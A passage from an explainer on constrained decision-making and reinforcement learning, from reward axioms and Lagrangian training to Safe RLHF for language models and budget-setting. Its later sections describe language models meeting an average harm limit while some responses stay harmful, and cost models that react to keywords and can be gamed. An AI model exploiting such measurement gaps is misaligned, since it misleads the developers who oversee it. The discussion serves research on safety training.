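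In a sequential problem, this utility applies to a whole history, whereas a reward applies to a single step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that the reward at each step could be the change in the utility of the history so far. But calculating that change may require remembering the whole history. They therefore ask when a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

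This requires a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, but may never reverse it. For example, suppose γ is 1 and a fair coin decides between two trips, one of which must begin with an extra stop. The decision maker should not mind which trip gets the stop, because the chances of taking each trip and of making the stop are even either way.

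Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history),

where r is the reward and the discount γ may differ from step to step. They present this as settling the hypothesis without confirming or refuting it: on their reading of Sutton's words, it is true of exactly those goals that obey the axioms. Goals with limits often don't.

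### A limit on the average reverses a preference

Suppose a van must use at most 45 kWh on average, and we add a slow route Z that takes 100 minutes and uses 20 kWh. Route A uses 50 kWh, which exceeds the limit, so C is preferable to A. Now suppose the van takes Z half the time, based on a coin toss, and the driver chooses the route the other half.

| Option | Average time (minutes) | Average charge (kWh) | Within the limit? |
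|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | No |
| C | 80 | 30 | Yes |
| Half A, half Z | 80 | 35 | Yes |
| Half C, half Z | 90 | 25 | Yes |

Both mixtures are feasible and the one with A is ten minutes faster, so A is now preferable to C. Independence rules out this change because Z is the same in both mixtures, so no utility function can represent the preference. A utility function gives A a fixed number, but under this limit, how much A's extra 5 kWh matters depends on what else could have happened. When Z is possible, its unused allowance covers the excess.

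### An absolute limit has no break-even point

If the van must never need more than 45 kWh, B is better than C because it is four minutes faster, and C is better than A because A is forbidden. Continuity then requires some lottery between B and A to be exactly as good as C, but no such lottery exists. A lottery with even a one-in-a-million chance of A might break the limit, so it is worse than C. A lottery with no chance of A is simply B, which is better than C.

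The limit on the average fails this test as well. A mixture of B and A respects it as long as B has a probability of at least 5/8. At 5/8 the average time is 70 minutes, which beats C's 80. Any lower probability of B breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than C, so the preference flips without ever passing through indifference. (Bowling and colleagues also say that constrained problems violate continuity, but their example treats as infeasible a history that has to be feasible for their independence example to work.)

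An absolute limit needn't violate independence. Suppose the driver ranks lotteries by their probability of breaking the limit and uses average time only to break ties. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which of the two ranks higher. This is lexicographic choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) cites a 1954 result by Hausner that preferences of this kind can always be represented by a lexicographic utility, which is a list of numbers compared in order instead of a single number. In the paper's example, a planner with four steps left finds that going left and going right are equally safe, so it goes right, where the reward is higher. The planner must track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

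### Only weighted sums become a Markov reward

For sequential problems, Skalse and Abate consider an MDP with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected return under each reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, they prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

The van example shows why this excludes limits on averages. If each kWh counts as w minutes, C beats A only when w is above 1, but the half-and-half mixture with A beats the half-and-half mixture with C only when w is below 1, so no single w gives both rankings.

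One rule Skalse and Abate consider is to bring one return up to a threshold and then maximise another, ranking policies that miss the threshold by how close they come. A single reward can reproduce this rule in only three cases. In the first, every policy meets the threshold, as when the van has a 60 kWh battery, so only time matters. In the second, no policy exceeds it, so only charge matters. In the third, the two returns rank all policies the same way. The limit doesn't force a trade-off in any of these cases. A single reward can't reproduce lexicographic choice either, except in similar special cases. Skalse and Abate had stated the conclusion more bluntly in the title of an earlier abstract, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

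The result depends on two choices. First, the new reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one. Making the right policy optimal is trivial if that policy uses no randomness or memory. For example, a reward of 1 for each road on route B and 0 for every other road makes B the best route. But someone has to know that B is the answer before writing this reward, so the reward doesn't help find the route. Skalse and Abate also argue that a learning program seldom reaches the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

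Second, the new problem must have the same states as the old one. This doesn't rule out expressing a limit by adding something to the state, which works for some limits. A well-chosen penalty also works for some.

### A large penalty

In the earlier example of four routes with uncertain weather, we can add a fixed penalty to the travel time whenever the van runs flat. The table gives each route's average score, where lower is better.

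| Penalty (minutes) | Motorway | Ridge road | Valley road | Town road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 85 |
| 100 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| 500 | 155 | 90 | 100 | 85 |

Above 400 minutes, the penalty makes the town road the best choice, as an absolute limit would. For any finite list of options, a large enough penalty gives the same choice as an absolute limit, provided at least one option never breaks the limit. But how large it must be depends on the list. Suppose a coast road opens that takes 75 minutes and runs the battery flat one day in a thousand. It beats the town road unless the penalty exceeds 10,000 minutes. A road with a smaller risk would need an even larger penalty, so no finite penalty works for every list. This is the failure of continuity again, since an absolute limit, unlike a finite penalty, has no break-even point.

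A penalty between 67 and 400 minutes selects the ridge road, as does a chance limit of 10 per cent. This match is fragile too. If gales occur on 12 per cent of days instead of 5, with fewer calm days, the ridge road breaks the chance limit and only the town road is acceptable. But with a penalty of 100 minutes, the ridge road still has the best score, 77 against the town road's 85. The penalty adds the same number of minutes for each percentage point of risk, so, like other weights, it can miss unsupported options.

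### An infinite penalty

An infinite penalty removes the dependence on the list. Any route that might run the battery flat has an infinitely bad average score, however small the risk, so the best remaining route is the one an absolute limit would select. But a utility function can't assign an infinite value. Also, if every available route carries some risk, they all score the same, and the driver has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a thousand to a risk of one in two. The lexicographic ranking handles this case sensibly by choosing the smallest risk, but it needs two numbers instead of one.

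Sequential problems add the difficulty of knowing when to apply the penalty. Suppose a detour at the start of the trip uses 5 kWh. Without the detour, B is better than C. With it, B needs 47 kWh and C needs 35, so C is better. Adding the same first step to both routes has reversed their order, which violates the fifth axiom. A Markov reward defined only on roads cannot depend on whether the van took the detour.

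Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. If two Markov rewards rank all possible histories the same way, and the discount factor is at least one half, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. A score that penalises each kWh more heavily once the total passes 45 is a nonlinear function of total energy use, so no Markov reward can turn the plain total into that score while the states stay the same.

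### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The difficulty disappears if the state includes the battery level, as in McMahan and Zhu's method, because the same road can then have different rewards at different levels of charge.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to learning programs in *Sauté RL* (from "safety augmented"). After every step, their method subtracts the safety cost from the remaining budget, with an adjustment if later costs count for less. While the budget is at least zero, the program incurs the ordinary cost of the task. Once the budget is below zero, the cost is infinite. Safety costs are never negative, so a budget that has fallen below zero can't recover, and respecting the limit at every step is the same as respecting it at the end.

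McMahan and Zhu's method also produces an ordinary MDP without limits, but it deletes the actions that might exceed the budget instead of penalising them. Sootla and colleagues' version changes only the environment, so most existing learning algorithms can run on it unaltered. A single policy can also learn to handle many budgets, because the initial budget is the starting value of one state variable.

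Since a learning program can't compute with infinity, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a large number n. They prove that, as n grows, the minimum value of the objective rises towards its value under the infinite penalty. For any particular n, though, the penalty is finite, so the best solution may still include some chance of exceeding the limit if that chance is small enough.

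So a single reward can express an absolute limit if the state is large enough and the penalty is infinite, and can approximate it otherwise. Adding the amount spent to the state turns chance limits and CVaR limits into limits on averages, but these still violate independence. For a chance limit, a program can give each trip a mark of 1 if it went over budget and 0 if it didn't, so a 10 per cent limit becomes a limit of 0.1 on the average mark. Similarly, for a fixed value of t, the formula for CVaR is an average of something the program can calculate from each trip's total.

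Methods of this type therefore still need a penalty of the right size. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) applies such a method to limits on averages, chance limits and CVaR limits. The method records the exact cost so far and reduces the reward on the steps where the cost goes over the limit. Unlike a single penalty on the whole expected cost, these reductions can be used to identify which actions caused the overrun.

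For limits on long-run averages, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) avoids infinite penalties. The method's state also tracks accumulated use, but each step's reward is adjusted only by the change in a smooth function of that running total. Over many steps, these changes add up to the difference between the function's first and last values, because the intermediate values cancel. The reward stays bounded, which makes it possible to bound both the shortfall in return and the total overrun, but not to rule out overruns.

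### Rewards that change during learning

A changing reward may be able to express a limit on an average even if no fixed reward can. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of a policy's occupancy measure, which is its long-run frequencies of states and actions. Examples include constrained MDPs and exploring a place by visiting all its parts as evenly as possible.

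Zahavy and colleagues first show that a fixed Markov reward isn't enough in general, because some of these goals require a policy that chooses actions at random, and a fixed reward never requires one. They then set up a game between two algorithms. In each round, one sets a reward for every state and action, the other looks for a policy that earns as much of it as possible, and the first changes the rewards in response. The average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the best one, even if no single policy is good. With suitable algorithms, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

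Suppose a van can use at most 45 kWh per trip on average. On each trip, the driver minimises time + w × charge. After the trip, w rises by 0.02 for every kWh used above 45, or falls by 0.02 for every kWh below.

| Trip | Price w (minutes per kWh) | Best route | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | A | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | A | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | A | +0.10 |
| 4 | 1.05 | C | −0.30 |

The penalty then returns to 0.75 and the cycle repeats. Over four trips the van averages 45 kWh and 65 minutes, and no mixture of the routes can do better. Each trip has a single objective, but no fixed penalty would produce this pattern, because even at a penalty of 1, routes A and C only tie.

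The paper's title therefore claims more than the result supports, if "reward" has Sutton's meaning. Zahavy and colleagues show that an algorithm for maximising reward is enough as a component, but the limit itself is in the rule that adjusts the rewards. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues come closer to a fixed reward by including the weight on the limit in the state. In training, their program samples many weights and learns what to do at each, so the reward is a fixed function of the situation and the weight. In use, a separate rule still has to update the weight. Both methods enforce limits on averages, so neither prevents a battery from running flat on a particular trip.

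### Is it irrational to violate the axioms?

The axioms began as a description of rational preference, so one could argue that goals that violate them are confused. This argument is fairly convincing for a limit on the average that applies to a single trip. Suppose the driver picks the half-and-half lottery between A and Z, which averages 80 minutes, and the coin selects A. If the limit applies again at that point, A breaks it and the driver has to switch to C. The lottery was therefore really between C and Z, with an average of 90 minutes. If the limit doesn't apply again, the driver takes a route that would have been forbidden without the coin. Blau's dilemma came from the same choice about when a limit applies.

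The objection has much less force when the average is over trips that all take place. Independence is appealing because only one outcome of a lottery happens, so it seems wrong for the others to affect its value. But if a depot sends half its vans along A and half along Z, both outcomes happen, and the electricity that one half saves is available to the other. It is then natural to evaluate the whole fleet's day as a single outcome, and the limit on the average becomes an absolute limit on the fleet's total. Independence appears to be violated only when the division of the fleet is treated as a gamble.

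Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the axioms should govern goals. They point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five, often without noticing. Completeness, for example, requires that of any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, either one ranks above the other or they rank exactly equal. It also rules out the view that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure.

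Against independence, they cite the Allais paradox. In the usual version, many people prefer a certain million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice differs from the first only in that both options replace an 89 per cent chance of one million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million too.

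Bowling and colleagues had already argued that evidence about human behaviour doesn't settle the question, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. That is a fair reply to experiments in which people make mistakes, but it doesn't address people whose preferences still violate the axioms after careful thought. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers understand what a reward leaves out and be open to other ways of stating goals, including constraints, without asking them to abandon rewards.

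In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) draw on evolutionary biology to argue that living things routinely break the axioms. A bacterium has to keep its temperature, acidity and salt balance within survivable ranges, and they see each of these as a limit to respect, not a quantity to maximise. They accept that having several needs doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula could combine them into one number. But they argue that the hypothesis fails for an animal gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk, because the animal faces a constrained MDP, which can violate the independence axiom.

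This argument conflates two kinds of limit. A lethal temperature is an absolute limit, since being too cold tomorrow doesn't make up for overheating today. A single reward can express it with an infinite penalty, provided the state includes the relevant information. The independence problem arises only for the risk budget, which limits an expected value. It isn't obvious that animals have such budgets, because an animal that accepts more danger when the food is better may be weighing danger against food.

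Their case against completeness is weaker. Completeness requires that one decision maker can rank its own prospects. They point out that organisms in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking, but a grasshopper never has to choose between its own life and that of a blade of grass.

Abel and Ho (2026), two of the three 2024 authors, put the question more neutrally in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They compare a reward to a sentence and the preferences it represents to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards mean the same thing if they rank policies alike. In their catalogue of ways to state a goal, constrained, lexicographic and satisficing goals (the last ask only for a good enough result) can all express more than a Markov reward can. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should obey, but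 suspect that researchers chose the usual ones largely because those axioms make a policy's value easy to compute.

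## How well do learning systems keep to limits set in training?

A learning program doesn't know in advance how much reward its actions will bring or how much they will count towards the limit, so it has to find a good policy and the right penalty for exceeding the limit at the same time. The usual method, *primal-dual* training, adjusts the policy and the size of the penalty, called the multiplier, together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violation and notes that the method needs relatively few changes to the code of a standard algorithm.

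### A price that rises and falls

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Change the policy a little to increase the reward minus the price times the cost, where the cost is the average use of the limited quantity.
2. Measure how far the new policy's cost is from the limit.
3. Raise the price in proportion if the cost is over the limit, and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero.

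In the earlier example with changing rewards, the driver switched immediately to the best route at each price, but a learning program usually moves more gradually. Suppose it is learning how often to send the van along route A instead of route C, and the van may use at most 45 kWh on average. For any mix of the two routes, using one more kWh saves one minute, so using more charge is worthwhile when the price is below 1 minute per kWh. In each round, the program changes the average charge by 10 × (1 − price) kWh, then raises the price by 0.2 for each kWh above 45 or lowers it by 0.2 for each kWh below.

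| Round | Average charge (kWh) | Price after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.5 |

After four rounds the values return to where they started, and the cycle repeats. This happens because the penalty weight is a running total of past violations. In round 2 the van is exactly at its limit, but the weight is still 1.5, so the program keeps cutting the charge and ends up 5 kWh below the limit.

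Averaging helps because the swings cancel out. A van that picks one of the four rounds' policies at random averages 45 kWh and 65 minutes, as in the earlier example. But averaging requires storing all those policies, and Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, consider it impossible for a large language model.

The alternative is to damp the swings. Engineers call a correction based on a running total *integral control*. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a *proportional* term, which depends only on the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. If the van's price is the running total plus 0.05 for each kWh currently over the limit, the charges become 50, 42.5, 43.8, 46.9, 44.7 and 44.2 kWh, and stay within 1 kWh of the limit from the fifth round on.

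Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The plain method overshot the limit or oscillated in most of the tasks. Making the penalty weight react faster removed the oscillations, as Szepesvári's advice about speeds would suggest, but the robots earned less reward because the weight kept jumping between extremes. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the reward high. Adding a third term, which raises the penalty weight while the limited quantity is still rising, removed the overshoot in one task.

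These terms need tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, instead estimate the disturbances that make the cost fluctuate and correct for them. They also start with a limit near the current cost and tighten it gradually. This deliberately permits some violations early on, which matters if the training takes place on a real robot. Their method reduced the number of violations by up to 74 per cent and their size by up to 89 per cent. Another remedy adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that this steadied the Lagrange multiplier and brought the policy within the limit sooner.

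### What it costs to demand no violations

How much experience a program needs depends on whether it may break the limit slightly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a program that can ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state. There are S states and A actions, each step earns between 0 and 1 of each reward, and the result must be within ε of the best expected return. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

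- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the policy may miss the limit by ε;
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) if it may not miss the limit at all.

γ is the discount factor, and ζ, the Slater constant, is the largest margin by which any policy can exceed the required level. The first figure is the same as for learning with no limit. The second can be much larger, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

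The program needs the extra samples because it must leave a safety margin. It has only estimates, so it must aim slightly above the required level to be sure of reaching it. To gain a margin m, it can mix in the safest policy with probability m/ζ, which may reduce the return by up to m/(ζ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, that loss is ten times the margin. The margin must therefore be a tenth of the permitted loss, so the estimates must be ten times as precise, which takes 100 times as many samples. If ζ is 0.1 instead, the factor is 10,000. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) finds the same extra factor, 1/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), when it shrinks the error in this way.

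Programs that have no simulator and learn by acting need a similar amount of data. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) gave an early bound of S²AH³/ε² for small violations, where H is the number of steps in each attempt. One factor of S arose because limits on averages rule out a policy that is best from every state, which a standard proof technique needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes that factor, which cuts the bound a thousandfold when there are 1,000 states, and gives a bound of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for no violations. The bound for small violations in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows in proportion to the number of limits.

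These results are for problems small enough that every state can be listed. When a neural network represents the policy, primal-dual training doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit even on average, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for instance when a user asks how to commit a crime.

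Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to handle this conflict by setting a limit on harm. They asked people separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmful, and whether each response was safe in all 14 categories of harm. They used the answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, in which a cost above zero means harmful. They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin.

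Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. The limit does not account for all of the improvement, because each round used new human judgements, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

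A more direct test compared the limit with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the limit did, as judged by GPT-4. This is reasonable evidence for adjusting the weight during training, although the weights tested were far apart and one between 2 and 5 might have done better.

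### Limits on the length of an answer

Language models that reason step by step often write far more than they need to. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to solve mathematics problems with a limit on the average number of *tokens* (word fragments) per answer. If a batch of answers averages 10 per cent over the limit, the weight of the length penalty rises by 0.1 times a fixed step size.

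At first the penalty applied to every token, and the model's answers shrank to almost nothing early in training. The penalty was then applied only to the excess over the limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a penalty weight of 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50 per cent over, so it earns 0.9 points instead of 1. With a limit of 1,500, this change raised accuracy from 47.4 to 48.3 per cent and cut the average length from 3,281 to 2,119 tokens. The weight was also capped so that a short wrong answer could never score higher than a long correct one, which means the limit is not met if enforcing it would take a higher weight.

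The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests for two small models. The limit was 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for DeepSeek.

| Training | DeepScaleR: accuracy (%) | DeepScaleR: tokens | DeepSeek: accuracy (%) | DeepSeek: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1 | 5,176 | 46.7 | 9,940 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 3,484 | 44.5 | 4,892 |
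| Fixed length penalty | 47.2 | 3,277 | 43.6 | 4,382 |
| Repeated pruning | 49.7 | 2,819 | 43.9 | 3,015 |
| Limit with a moving price | 50.3 | 2,462 | 44.6 | 2,914 |

The limit did better than the fixed penalty on both accuracy and length, though the comparison covers only one penalty setting. The limit doesn't explain all of the shortening, since ordinary reinforcement learning also made answers a third to a half shorter, probably because training capped answers at about 4,000 tokens.

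Average answer length on the tests also exceeded the limits. In training, the average settled near the limit, but the DeepScaleR model trained with a limit of 2,000 tokens averaged 2,462 on the tests. It used 1,556 on one test and 3,976 on the hardest, which consists of competition problems. With a limit of 1,000, it averaged 1,643. A limit on an average applies to the mix of questions used in training, so a harder mix can push the average over the limit even if the model doesn't change.

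Some methods set a target length instead of a limit. *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalises answers that fall short of the budget as well as those that exceed it. A target can make easy answers longer. One method that Liu and colleagues tested aims for an exact length, and it used 3,734 tokens on a test where the original model used 3,019. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) swaps the objective and the limit, minimising the length of the reasoning while keeping performance above a set level. This suits a developer who knows what accuracy is acceptable but not how many tokens are needed to reach it.

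### Is a moving price better than a fixed one?

A fixed weight can work well, but someone has to find it, and a weight that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks and looked in each task for the one that gave the fewest violations without clearly reducing the reward. The chosen weights ranged from 0.3 to 10, and in one task no weight qualified.

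Tetteh and Fleming used fixed penalty weights for their own method, ranging from 0.06 to 30 depending on the task. In a trial with a simulated four-legged robot, the final return was −628 with a weight that changed during training, and averaged 2,656 with fixed weights. They ran the trial with the changing weight only once, and they don't claim that fixed weights are better in general.

Pandit and colleagues also use a fixed penalty weight, but apply it only to the amount by which the average harm score exceeds the limit. If the reward can't vary by more than R, a weight of R/ε keeps the violation below ε, because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any possible gain in reward. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the weight would have to be 100. In their experiments they used a moderate weight without calculating R, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the models they trained. Human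 judges preferred their model's responses in about 60 per cent of comparisons. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model, so this result doesn't show which change helped.

### When the limit is missed

Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard methods on a task in which a simulated robot moves between goals in a field of hazards. The limit was an average of 25 steps in hazards per attempt. The three methods with the highest rewards averaged 47 to 52 steps, about twice the limit, and a fourth averaged 55. Only the fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), kept to the limit, averaging 19 steps, but its reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three highest.

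They then tried four stricter approaches, including one that puts the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL does. Stronger penalties reduced the reward almost to zero, yet the worst tenth of attempts still had an average cost above 130. The runs based on Sauté RL used finite penalties, and none came close to meeting the limit.

Results were much better on tasks that involved running without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run on three of four such tasks, and ordinary methods also succeeded in single runs that used a lower limit in training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a program can learn to respect a limit if attempts that are both safe and well rewarded are common enough. On one running task, every attempt by their method was safe and most earned a high reward. On one navigation task, only 7 per cent of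 attempts were safe, though some of those earned a high reward. The explanation is plausible, but all the successes were in running and all the failures in navigation, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

### When only the average is safe

CPO's average cost was 19, which is within the limit, but its worst tenth of attempts averaged 139, more than five times the limit. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this.

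In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) find the same problem in language models and call it "safety compensation". If one response has a harm score of −10 and another +5, the average of −2.5 meets the limit even though the second response is harmful. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer, because its average harm score was already below the limit.

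Their remedy is to count scores below zero as zero. The two responses then average +2.5, and the model can reduce this only by fixing the harmful one. Training on this measure reduced the number of unsafe responses. Liu and colleagues also ignore the unused part of the allowance when they score an answer, but they still adjust the penalty according to the average length, because they want hard problems to use tokens that easy ones save. That makes sense for tokens but not for safety, because a very polite reply to one user doesn't make up for dangerous instructions to another.

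Other successors to Safe RLHF change the limit or how it is applied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model meets the limit, which Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee. This protects against errors in estimating the average, but not against safety compensation. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, so that a few very harmful responses count even if the average is low. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes its answer.

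### When the measure is wrong

A model can also stay within a limit on a harm score that doesn't measure harm correctly. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even in harmless responses. When a user wanted sensitive information from government databases, the cost model gave 0.70, which counts as unsafe, to a reply that refused and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. A limit on this score discourages some refusals and can let through harmful responses that avoid those words.

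They trace part of the problem to the use of comparisons. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the cost model still learns to give one of them a higher score, which can be high enough to classify it as unsafe. Six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, the cost models from the second and third rounds misclassified about one response in seven.

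Pandit and colleagues trained their replacement only on safe-or-unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. It has its own bias, because they labelled any response that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the actual user's purpose. A limit on this score could stop a model from answering a locksmith's legitimate question.

Checking the score used in training can't reveal this kind of failure, because the model has learned to keep that score low. Safe RLHF's figure of 2.45 per cent is more informative because it comes from people who read the responses.

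## How should the limits be set, and what do badly set limits cost?

A limit on the right measure can still be set at the wrong level. Unlike a battery's capacity, the right reserve for a fleet of vans or the right budget for a health service isn't something people can look up. They usually have to try a level, see what they give up to meet it, and adjust it.

### Choosing a level by trial

First optimising each criterion alone gives the useful range for the limits. For the van, this selects A and C, so only charge limits between 30 and 50 kWh and deadlines between 60 and 80 minutes are worth trying.

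With three or more criteria, ranges found this way can be too narrow. Suppose tolls also matter and the choice is between a fast road (60 minutes, 50 kWh, £2), an economical road (80 minutes, 30 kWh, £3), a free road (90 minutes, 45 kWh) and a tunnel (70 minutes, 40 kWh, £6). Optimising each criterion alone selects the first three, whose highest toll is £3. A planner who therefore tried no toll limit above £3 would never find the tunnel, although no other road dominates it.

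The next step is to pick a trial limit, solve the problem, and move the limit to see what changes. At 45 kWh the van takes B. Raising the limit to 49 kWh would save no time, but raising it to 50 would save 16 minutes. Lowering the limit by 3 kWh would add no time, and lowering it by 15 would add only 4 minutes. A fleet manager with these figures has little reason to stay at 45. But a program that reports only the effect of a very small change would report zero in both directions.

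Such multipliers are more useful when the choice is continuous. On the earlier 100-kilometre road, where the driver could choose any speed, the multiplier at 45 kWh is 1.2 minutes per kWh, which is a good estimate of the time saved by one extra kWh. For ten extra kWh, the estimate would be 12 minutes, but the true saving is 9.3 minutes, so it is safer to solve the problem again for a large change.

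Testing limits one at a time can also miss gains that require relaxing several together. Suppose the fastest road needs 50 kWh and costs £12 in tolls, and the limits are 45 kWh and £10. Relaxing either limit alone doesn't allow this road, because it still breaks the other. A planner should therefore also look at good options that narrowly break the limits, and work out how far the limits would have to be relaxed to allow them.

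The trials end when the decision maker no longer thinks the next improvement is worth what must be given up for it. This still requires a judgement about value, but most people find it easier to choose between two actual routes than to choose a weight in advance.

### When nothing is feasible

Suppose the van has 45 kWh, must arrive within 70 minutes and may spend up to £10 on tolls, which is more than any of its four routes costs. No route meets all three limits. To find out which limits conflict, the planner can drop one at a time and solve again. Without the toll limit, still no route qualifies, so tolls aren't the problem. Route A qualifies without the charge limit and route B without the deadline, so those two limits conflict. In a problem with hundreds of limits, the same procedure can find a small group that can't all be met, though there may be other such groups.

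The planner can then work out how far each limit would have to move. The van needs either 5 more kWh, for route A, or 6 more minutes, for route B. Some software minimises the total violation, but kWh and minutes can't be compared directly. Route A has the smaller overrun if only the numbers 5 and 6 are compared, but route B has the smaller one in percentages, because A exceeds the charge limit by 11 per cent and B exceeds the deadline by 9 per cent. Any rule for comparing the two overruns reintroduces weights.

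It is better to ask which limit can be relaxed. The battery's limit is physical, but the customer may be able to wait six minutes. If neither limit can be relaxed, the planner needs an option that wasn't on the list, such as a van with a larger battery.

### Separate limits and conflicting prices

Limits that seem reasonable one by one can still be inconsistent. Suppose the workshop with 10 hours of machine time gives 5 hours to chairs and 5 to tables because an even split seems fair. An extra hour is then worth about €22 on chairs and €45 on tables, so the two limits imply different values for time on the same machine. The workshop earns €671, compared with €707 under the best split.

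The same thing happens with public money. If a year of life costs £10,000 in one programme and £100,000 in another, moving £1 million from the second to the first loses 10 life-years and gains 100, a net gain of 90 at no extra cost. This assumes that the first programme can still expand at £10,000 per life-year and that somebody has the authority to move the money. As the cheaper programme expands, each additional life-year usually costs more, and moving more money stops producing a gain once an additional life-year costs the same in both programmes.

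Tengs and colleagues (1995) made the best-known attempt to measure such differences, in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*. They collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to controls on benzene, and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

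In a follow-up study of 185 of these measures, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving the money to the most cost-effective ones could save 60,200 more lives a year. Or the country could save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. Graham, who called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

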